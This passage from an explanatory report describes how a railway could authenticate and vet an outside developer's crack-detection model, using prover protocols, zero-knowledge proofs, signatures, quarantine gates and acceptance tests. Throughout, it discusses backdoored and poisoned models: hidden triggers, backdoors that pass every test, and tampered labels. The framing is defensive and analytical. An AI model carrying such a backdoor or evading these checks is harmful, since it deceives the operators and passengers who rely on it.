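3. If they disagree anywhere, the railway picks one disputed image and sends an inspector to that spot. It discards all the labels from the prover who was wrong and keeps the other's.
4. The railway runs both detectors on the images and chooses the one with fewer errors.

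For η = 1%, the railway needs about 10,000 images, again multiplied by a constant, and at most one inspection. One is enough because the method assumes that an honest prover never gives a false label, so a single false label identifies the liar. This is risky on a real railway, where an honest company might misjudge one faint crack. The railway would then discard all of that company's labels and rely on a dishonest rival. The method suits questions with a definite answer that an honest prover can always obtain. If honest mistakes are possible, the railway should inspect several disputed images.

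The provers can also save work by labeling only the images on which the two detectors differ, since images on which they agree can't affect the choice. If the railway accepts α = 1 + ε as well as a small η, the provers label on the order of 1 + 1/ε² images. For ε = 0.1, that is 101 times a constant, however small η is.

The hardest case is η = 0, because two detectors may differ on so few images that random sampling never finds one. In this case, Canetti and colleagues have the provers count the images on which the detectors differ. Suppose there are eight possible images, the detectors differ on four, and a dishonest prover claims five. The railway asks for the count in each half, and the liar answers 3 and 2, when the truth is 2 and 2. The honest prover disputes the first count, so the railway asks for that half to be divided again. The liar answers 2 and 1, when the truth is 1 and 1. The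 honest prover again disputes the first count, which covers two images. The liar now has to claim that the detectors differ on both, and the railway runs both detectors on the image that the honest prover disputes.

With 2^d possible inputs, this search takes d rounds. The railway can use the same procedure to draw random inputs on which the detectors differ, even if such inputs are extremely rare. It then gets a guarantee of α = 1 + ε with a single query of its own, or α = 3 + ε if some errors count more than others.

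However, the provers may have to go through all 2^d inputs. A grey image with one million pixels and 256 shades has d = 8 million, so they could never finish. The method is realistic only for models with very small inputs or a helpful structure. For example, the provers can work quickly if they know that each model depends on only a few of its input bits.

### What the impossibility results still show

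Canetti and colleagues also prove limits on any such protocol. One is that the railway has to be able to choose which image to check. Suppose two detectors differ only on a kind of crack that appears in 1 of 10,000 images. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as if the worse detector were right. If the railway gets only randomly chosen images with true labels, it can't tell who is lying until one of those cracks turns up, which takes about 10,000 images. In general, it needs about 1/η labelled images. It faces a similar limit if it can't find out how often each input occurs in use.

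When η = 0, provers who can only query the models may also need about 2^d queries. Suppose each of two models raises an alarm for a single secret input of its own, and one of the models is always right. Nobody can tell which until they happen to try one of the two secret inputs. This argument requires no unproved assumption.

The argument is less direct if the provers can read the models. It relies on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes a given logical formula true. Canetti and colleagues show how to solve it with a refereed learning protocol:

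1. Take a formula F and build two models from it. One outputs 1 if F is true and its first variable is true, and the other outputs 1 if F is true and its first variable is false.
2. Secretly pick one of the models at random and declare it the ground truth.
3. Run the protocol, playing both provers honestly, and see whether it chooses the secret model. Repeat this many times with new random picks.

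If some values make F true, the two models differ and only the secret one has no errors, so the protocol must pick it at least two thirds of the time. If no values make F true, both models always output 0, and the protocol can only pick at random, so it picks the secret one half the time. This difference in frequency shows whether F can be true, so a fast protocol would give a fast way to solve 3-SAT. Specifically, the provers or the verifier need at least about T/m time, where T is the time that 3-SAT requires and m is the number of clauses in F.

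Canetti and colleagues concluded from this that exponential time is unavoidable, because researchers widely assumed that 3-SAT needs it. OpenAI's AI refuted that assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explained that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The bound of T/m still holds, but T is no longer exponential, so their conclusion doesn't follow.

A weaker conclusion still holds. If no algorithm, even one that uses random choices, can solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length, then no general protocol with η = 0 runs in polynomial time either. Whether P equals NP is still open, but most researchers expect that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time. The refutation does not change the bound of about 2^d queries. It also does not speed up the existing protocol, because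 its provers have to count inputs, while solving 3-SAT only requires determining whether a satisfying one exists.

### Proving a test result for a secret model

If the developer keeps the weights secret, the railway can't run the detector itself to check a reported test result. A zero-knowledge proof can still show that the committed weights achieved the reported score on a given test set. But the proof is just as valid if the developer knew the test set in advance and trained the model on it.

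Liang and colleagues order the steps so that the developer cannot adapt the weights to the test examples. The auditor first chooses how to measure performance, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test examples and sends them to the developer, who computes the score and proves that it is correct.

zkLLMPoT proves only how the finished model performs, although its full title calls it a proof of training. It needs far less computation than Kaizen because the amount doesn't depend on how many steps the training took. For language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes between 41 and 59 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. For 13 billion weights, they estimate 131 seconds to produce it. They calculated these times by adding up measurements of the main operations on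 artificial inputs, so a complete proof for a real model may take longer. The commitment takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the developer makes it only once.

The order of the steps protects the buyer only if the examples are new. If the auditor picks them from a public collection, the developer may have trained on the whole collection before it committed. The audit reveals the examples, so the next version of the model needs new ones. The proof concerns a copy of the model with rounded weights, so the buyer should check that this is the version that runs.

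A developer could show that the running model is the tested one by proving every answer the service gives, but Arun and colleagues put the time at more than a minute per answer for a language model with 125 million weights. The railway's detector has to process 60 images a second, so hardware attestation is more practical for now.

A developer can also prove a formal property of a model, such as that small changes to an image don't change its answer, while keeping the weights secret. *Certified but Private* (2026) did this for small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Producing a proof took 45 seconds for a network with three layers of 20 units and 107 seconds for one with three layers of 1,024. The provider of a hosted detector might one day prove this way that it meets the railway's brightness requirement, but the networks in the paper are tiny compared with most image models.

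### Certifying fairness

The same methods can certify that a model treats two groups of people alike. An employer buying a hiring tool might want to know whether it works as well for women as for men. In the scheme by Liang and colleagues, the auditor can choose a set of examples for each group, and the developer proves how much the model's average error differs between the two sets.

Letting the developer see the test data in advance is especially harmful in this audit. If the employer publishes the past applications it will use, the developer can train the tool until the difference disappears on those applications, while new applicants still face the old bias. The employer should therefore keep the applications secret until the developer has committed to the weights.

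It also needs enough applications. The number required is highest when the tool makes the wrong decision about half the time in each group. In that case, about 770 applications per group are needed to estimate the difference in error rates to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. At 50 seconds each, proving the results for all 1,540 would take about 21 hours.

The measure of fairness matters too. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group are qualified. The tool shortlists all 50 qualified men and 10 unqualified ones, but only 40 of the 50 qualified women and no unqualified ones. It makes ten errors in each group, so the developer can prove that the error rates are equal, even though the tool shortlists 60 men and 40 women. An employer that cares about this difference should ask what share of qualified applicants the tool rejects in each group, which is 0% for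 men and 20% for women.

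## How could an authentication system decide whether to trust an outside developer's model?

The railway may now have a signature, a statement about the training, a clean backdoor scan and a set of test results for its detector. An authentication system can apply a written policy and a fixed order of checks to this evidence to decide whether to refuse the detector, accept it for limited use or accept it fully. Only the early checks are authentication in the strict sense, because the later ones concern how well the model works.

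### The order of the checks

The early checks follow CoSAI's order of signer, signature and claims. The buyer compares both the signer's identity and the claims with a deployment policy, which is the organisation's written rules on what it may run. A buyer of a safety-related model can extend this order with proofs, scans and its own tests:

| Step | What the railway does | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
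| 1. Identify the developer | Finds out which company is behind the signature and which subcontractors it uses | Refuse |
| 2. Check the identity against policy | Looks for the signing identity on its approved list | Refuse, or vet the developer first |
| 3. Check integrity | Verifies the signature, the hashes and the release number | Refuse, and tell the developer |
| 4. Check signed claims | Compares the claims about data, base model and test results with the policy | Quarantine if a claim is missing, refuse if one breaks the policy |
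| 5. Weigh proofs and scans | Checks any proof of training and looks for backdoors | Investigate, and refuse if the evidence is strong |
| 6. Run acceptance tests | Tests the detector on new images that the developer has never seen | Refuse |

The checks that take the least effort come first. Looking up an identity takes seconds, whereas testing all five kinds of defect requires at least 14,975 defects. The railway should record the hash in step 3 so that everyone afterwards works on the same file.

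The policy can include rules about things nobody has signed. CoSAI's example is a ban on pickle, a file format that can run hidden code when opened. The railway should apply a rule like this before anyone loads the detector, even for a scan.

An authentication system should have an option besides accepting or rejecting a model, because evidence will often be missing. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate" that can allow, block or quarantine a model. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and comes in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing and what would fix the problem, such as a signature or a safer format. The team may also load the model on an isolated computer. If this triggers an attempt to contact an outside network, the gate blocks the model.

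Tan and colleagues have published a design and a plan for testing it, but no results. They plan to count a step of an attack as covered if at least one of the gate's rules reacts to it. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless models, which will matter just as much because a gate that quarantined every model would do very well on the first measure. They acknowledge that subtle backdoors can get past the gate.

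They also want the gate to restrict what an accepted model can do, for example by limiting its access to files and networks. The detector's computer needs no internet connection while the train is moving and no access to the brakes. Blocking both would limit the harm from malicious code, but it wouldn't stop the model from missing a crack.

Quarantine also needs a deadline and a person in charge. If the developer hasn't supplied a missing claim after, say, 30 days, the railway should refuse the detector. Otherwise, someone under pressure to get the detector running may assume it's fine because it has sat in quarantine for months without incident.

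The railway never receives a hosted detector as a file, so it has to replace the integrity check with hardware attestation or a comparison of outputs. The European Patent Office's *Machine Learning Model Certification* (2024), the record of a 2020 patent application, describes such a comparison. A certifier sends the customer test inputs, the customer runs them through the hosted model, and the certifier compares the outputs with those it expects. The certifier uses each input only once, so the provider can't use an earlier check to prepare its answers. The provider could still switch to another model afterwards, so the railway would need to repeat the check at unpredictable times.

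### How much can the supplier's signatures support?

Developers differ in how much they sign, and CoSAI describes three levels of maturity:

- **Level 1, basic integrity.** The developer signs the model as a single sealed object.
- **Level 2, chaining and lineage.** Signatures also link the model to what it came from, such as its base model, so the buyer can follow the chain backwards.
- **Level 3, structured attestations and policy.** Signed claims about the model's development, properties and compliance come in a form that software can read, so the buyer can check them against its policy automatically.

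With a level 1 supplier, the railway can complete the identity and integrity checks but has few claims to examine. The levels describe only the paperwork, so a level 3 developer can still supply a bad detector.

Buyers and suppliers will often be at different levels. When a supplier offers only basic signatures, CoSAI wants an advanced buyer's system to "gracefully degrade" by running the checks that are still possible. This is practical, but if the railway asks for less whenever a developer provides less, a developer with something to hide will provide as little as it can. The railway should make up for missing claims with more tests or a narrower use, and refuse the model if neither is possible.

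### Two earlier designs

Several parts of this procedure are older than the current signing formats. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), Stokes, England and Kane of Microsoft proposed a system called VAMP, which they adapted from a system for authenticating photographs and videos. Each data set, program and model gets a signed manifest containing its hashes. A model's manifest also points to the manifests of its training data and base model, so a buyer can trace the whole chain. The system stores the manifests, or their hashes, in a public ledger.

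VAMP lets a developer check its data before training and batch by batch during training. This would detect changes made to the railway's images on their way to the developer, but not changes a labelling firm made before signing them, so Stokes and colleagues go too far when they describe a system's integrity as "assured" once all the hashes match. They also expected it to be fairly easy to identify who had signed a model, because models were much rarer than photographs and videos. That reason is weaker now that Hugging Face hosts nearly two million models.

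*Machine Learning Model Validation and Authentication*, a Philips patent application (Stapleton and Tahmasebi Maraghoosh, 2022), describes giving the model a secret digital key as its input. The provider records the model's response when training the model. Later, perhaps just before a nurse uses the model on a patient's data, the software feeds in the key again and raises an alarm if the response has changed. The software can also use the key to look up the model's version, licence and permitted users in a table. The patent application also covers encrypting the weights.

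This can reveal a change to the model in a computer's working memory, which hashing the stored file would miss. But comparing outputs for one key can miss a change that affects only other inputs, such as the yellow-paint backdoor. More importantly, the design relies on the provider being honest. Much of the application is about protecting the provider from unlicensed users, but the railway needs protection from the provider. If the backdoor was there when the provider recorded the correct response, the model will pass every time.

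### Vetting the developer

Neither design helps the railway decide which developers to put on its approved list. The railway has to examine the company as well as the file to make that decision.

The railway first needs the developer's legal identity, because a signature made with an email login identifies an account but not a person or company the railway could sue. It should look the company up in the official register, confirm that the person signing the contract is authorised to do so, and check that the same company controls the signing account. A code-signing certificate can help, because the issuer of an organisation-validated certificate checks the organisation before naming it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) contain the minimum rules for issuers of publicly trusted certificates. If a genuine company has no assets or insurance, the railway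 could identify it after a derailment and still recover nothing.

Many developers will offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to ISO (2023), the standard deals with risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A certified developer should have policies, assigned responsibilities and a way to correct mistakes, but the certificate doesn't cover its detector. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* makes the same point about the older standard for quality management, and adds that certification doesn't guarantee that every product will meet its requirements.

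Management certificates still have some value. According to Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, customers may expect any organisation with an accredited certificate to specify the characteristics of its products, monitor them, and run effective internal audits. A developer with such a certificate is therefore more likely to have the training records the railway asks for.

The railway should read the certificate closely, though, because it may cover only one department (AIQI, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*). A developer could have certified its chatbot team but not the people who built the detector. ISO doesn't issue certificates itself, so the railway should also find out who issued this one and whether an accreditation body has approved them. ISO published extra requirements for auditors of AI management systems in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). The certificate lasts three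 years, with a shorter audit every year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. These audits can take as little as two days and consist of meetings and document reviews, so they are unlikely to uncover a few doctored images.

The railway's own audit can be much narrower. Its auditor could pick one model the developer has already released and ask the developer's staff to trace it back to the training run, the data and the people who labelled a few randomly chosen images. A developer that can't do this for an old model probably won't be able to do it for the detector.

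A good track record is limited evidence that a developer's models are sound. If a developer has sold ten models and nobody has found a serious defect in any of them, the zero-failure formula rules out only defect rates above about 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 2% would take 149 models with no serious defects found. A model with an undiscovered backdoor would also count as free of defects. The railway may learn more by asking earlier customers what happened when something went wrong, and whether the developer told them about the fault or waited for them to find it.

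Finally, the developer should name its subcontractors, including the labelling firm, the cloud provider and the source of any base model. The railway could require the labelling firm to sign its own labels, as VAMP would allow, so that the developer couldn't change them without leaving a mismatch. The policy should also treat a new labelling firm as a change that needs approval, because the signature on the finished detector will look the same whoever did the labelling.

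### A worked decision

Suppose the railway estimates, after the vetting, a 2% chance that a detector from this developer has a serious defect. Sound detectors pass the railway's acceptance tests 95% of the time, and defective ones pass 30%. These numbers are invented.

Out of 10,000 such detectors, 9,800 are sound and 9,310 of those pass. The other 200 are defective, and 60 of those pass. The chance that a detector that passed is defective is therefore

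60 / (60 + 9,310) ≈ 0.64%

If accepting a sound detector gains the railway $50,000 and accepting a defective one costs it $5 million, the average result of accepting is

0.9936 × $50,000 − 0.0064 × $5,000,000 ≈ $17,700

Refusing gains nothing, so the railway should accept.

Now suppose the defect is a well-hidden backdoor, and defective detectors also pass 95% of the time. Then 190 of the 200 defective detectors pass, and the chance of a defect after a pass is 190 / 9,500, or 2%, the same as before the test. Accepting now loses $51,000 on average, so the railway should refuse. More tests of the same kind wouldn't change this, because sound and defective detectors would pass them equally often.

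Full acceptance pays only if the chance of a defect is below $50,000 / $5,050,000, or about 0.99%. In practice, only some defects will be hidden. With these numbers, acceptance stops paying if more than about a quarter of the serious defects are hidden. The railway can't measure that share, so the favourable result looks rather fragile.

Limited use changes the calculation because it reduces the possible loss. Suppose the railway runs the detector only on a freight line with slow trains. A sound detector then gains it $20,000, and a defective one costs $500,000:

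| | Chance of a defect after a pass | Accept fully | Accept for limited use | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal most defects | 0.64% | +$17,700 | +$16,700 | $0 |
| Defects are well hidden | 2% | −$51,000 | +$9,600 | $0 |

If the railway doesn't know whether the tests work, limited use is the sensible choice. It costs only about $1,000 more than full acceptance if they work, and avoids a large expected loss if they don't.

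Scans and proofs are useful here if they can distinguish sound detectors from those with hidden defects. Suppose a scanner catches half of the hidden defects and wrongly flags 2% of sound detectors. A clean scan would lower the chance of a defect from 2% to about 1.03%, which is still slightly too high for full acceptance. Better vetting that halved the starting chance to 1% would also fall slightly short on its own, but with a clean scan as well, the chance would be about 0.5% and the railway could accept the detector.

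Of the 630 detectors that fail in the first case, 490 are sound, so the railway should refuse a failed detector without accusing its developer of anything. If the railway lets the developer try again, it needs new test images.

The result depends heavily on the estimated loss. If a defect cost $10 million instead of $5 million, the railway should not fully accept the detector even in the favourable case. A derailment can also kill people, and a railway may have to keep that risk below a fixed limit no matter how much money the detector saves.

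### Renewal and revocation

The railway's approval should apply to one file, identified by its hash. After an update, the chance of a defect may be back near 2%. The railway can reuse its vetting of the company if nothing at the company has changed, but it should repeat the other checks. Until they are complete, it should normally keep the old version running. If the update fixes a dangerous fault, the railway might put it into limited use straight away.

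Approval should also expire. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes one such scheme, the Weight Custody Manifest, which is mainly meant to protect a provider's secret weights on a customer's computers. The program that runs the model gets the key to the weights only if it matches an approved version, and it must renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the program has to stop and delete the key. In a small demonstration, the software released a placeholder key to the approved program and refused it to a changed one. The demonstration used made-up hardware evidence, so it tested only the logic of the rule.

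The railway could instead let its own approval lapse every 30 days unless the safety team renews it. A train that missed an urgent warning would then run a withdrawn detector for 30 days at most. However, a fault in the renewal system could switch off every detector at once, so the railway needs enough inspectors to cover the line. The Agentic AI Foundation also warns that an approved program isn't necessarily a safe one. The safety team should therefore review recent misses and false alarms before each renewal, so that it doesn't become a formality.

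The signing certificate's expiry date is unrelated to whether the detector works. Since 1 March 2026, publicly trusted code-signing certificates can last at most 460 days, down from 39 months, according to Encryption Consulting, a security firm. The firm notes elsewhere that issuers must also revoke a certificate within 24 hours of confirming that its key has been compromised, but a thief may have had the key for months by then.

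After a thief steals the developer's signing key, the railway has to separate the files the developer signed from those the thief signed. The date on the signature may not help, because the thief can backdate it by changing a computer's clock. Stokes and colleagues point out that a public ledger preserves the order in which entries arrived. If the detector's entry is older than the theft, the railway can probably keep using the detector. Without such a record, the railway should quarantine everything signed with that key until the developer confirms each hash.

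If the railway discovers that a developer made a false claim, it should move all of that developer's models to limited use or quarantine and recheck the claims made about them. A lie about the base model, for example, gives the railway less reason to believe what the developer said about the training images or about any other model it supplied.

### Does the system favour established companies?

CoSAI says one benefit of signing is that trusted producers will get a larger market share. A new developer could reasonably see this as a problem, because it has no track record, may not be able to afford certification, and can't build a record if nobody buys its models.

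Better testing can partly make up for this. Suppose the railway estimates a 4% chance that a newcomer's detector has a serious defect, twice the figure for an established company. Passing one test lowers the chance to about 1.3%, which is still too high for full acceptance. Passing a second, independent test with the same pass rates lowers it to about 0.41%, which is low enough. The newcomer can therefore compete, but somebody has to pay for another set of cracked rails for the second test.

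Passing more tests doesn't help with well-hidden defects, since the figure stays at 4%. At that level, even limited use loses $800 on average. The newcomer would have to offer something that an established rival might refuse, such as training on the railway's own images and letting the railway replay parts of the training run. The railway should also check whether its 2% and 4% figures are justified. Ten clean models are weak evidence, so a company that has sold ten deserves only a modest advantage over one that has sold none.

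### Do signatures make buyers careless?

A valid signature shouldn't change the railway's estimate of the risk that a detector is backdoored, because a dishonest developer's backdoored detector has a valid signature just as often as an honest developer's sound one. A manager who sees a row of green ticks may still conclude that the detector is safe and cut the acceptance tests to save money.

The railway can reduce the problem by having the system display a message such as "Signed by the developer, unchanged since 3 March, no evidence about training data", which is harder to misread than "verified". The record that Tan and colleagues want their gate to produce would list missing claims in this way. The policy should also make full acceptance impossible without the acceptance tests. A determined manager could still overrule the system, but these measures would leave a record of who did so.

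### Who would discover a lie?

CoSAI's remedy, trusting a developer less after a false claim, deters lying only if the developer thinks it might be caught. Suppose a developer saves $100,000 by skipping a promised second round of labelling, and would lose $1 million in future sales if the railway found out. Lying pays if the chance of discovery is below 10%.

Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* describes a way to plan for false claims. For each claim, the system's designers name a claimant, who makes it; a believer, who acts on it; a verifier, who can find out whether it is false; and an arbiter, who responds if it is. In the guide's invented example, a phone maker signs its software updates and lists them in a public log. If a thief steals the signing key and signs a malicious update, somebody has to notice the false log entry. Phones will still install the update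 unless somebody also has the job of acting on that discovery.

Website certificates had this problem. Only a website's owner can say whether it authorised a certificate in its name, but the owner had no reliable way to see false ones. Documentation for the Claimant Model, distributed by Debian, explains that public certificate logs exist to solve this.

The railway could fill in the roles like this:

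| The developer's claim | Who could find it false | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Release 3 has this hash | The developer, by watching the public log | The railway's security team blocks the file |
| The detector has no base model | A laboratory that compares its weights with known models | The purchasing manager suspends the developer |
| Two inspectors labelled every image | An auditor who interviews the labelling firm | The purchasing manager withholds payment |
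| Release 3 missed 4 of 9,150 cracked rails | A second laboratory that tests the same file | The safety manager restricts the detector |

If the railway can't name a verifier for a claim, it should give the claim no weight. Another part of the same documentation, distributed by Debian, requires every claim to be falsifiable. This rules out claims like "We take data quality seriously" but allows "Two inspectors labelled every image", provided that the contract lets the auditor speak to the labelling firm.

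Naming verifiers won't deter a saboteur who needs to get only one backdoored detector onto the trains. To guard against such a saboteur, the railway has to control the training data, restrict the detector's use and keep its ultrasonic inspections.
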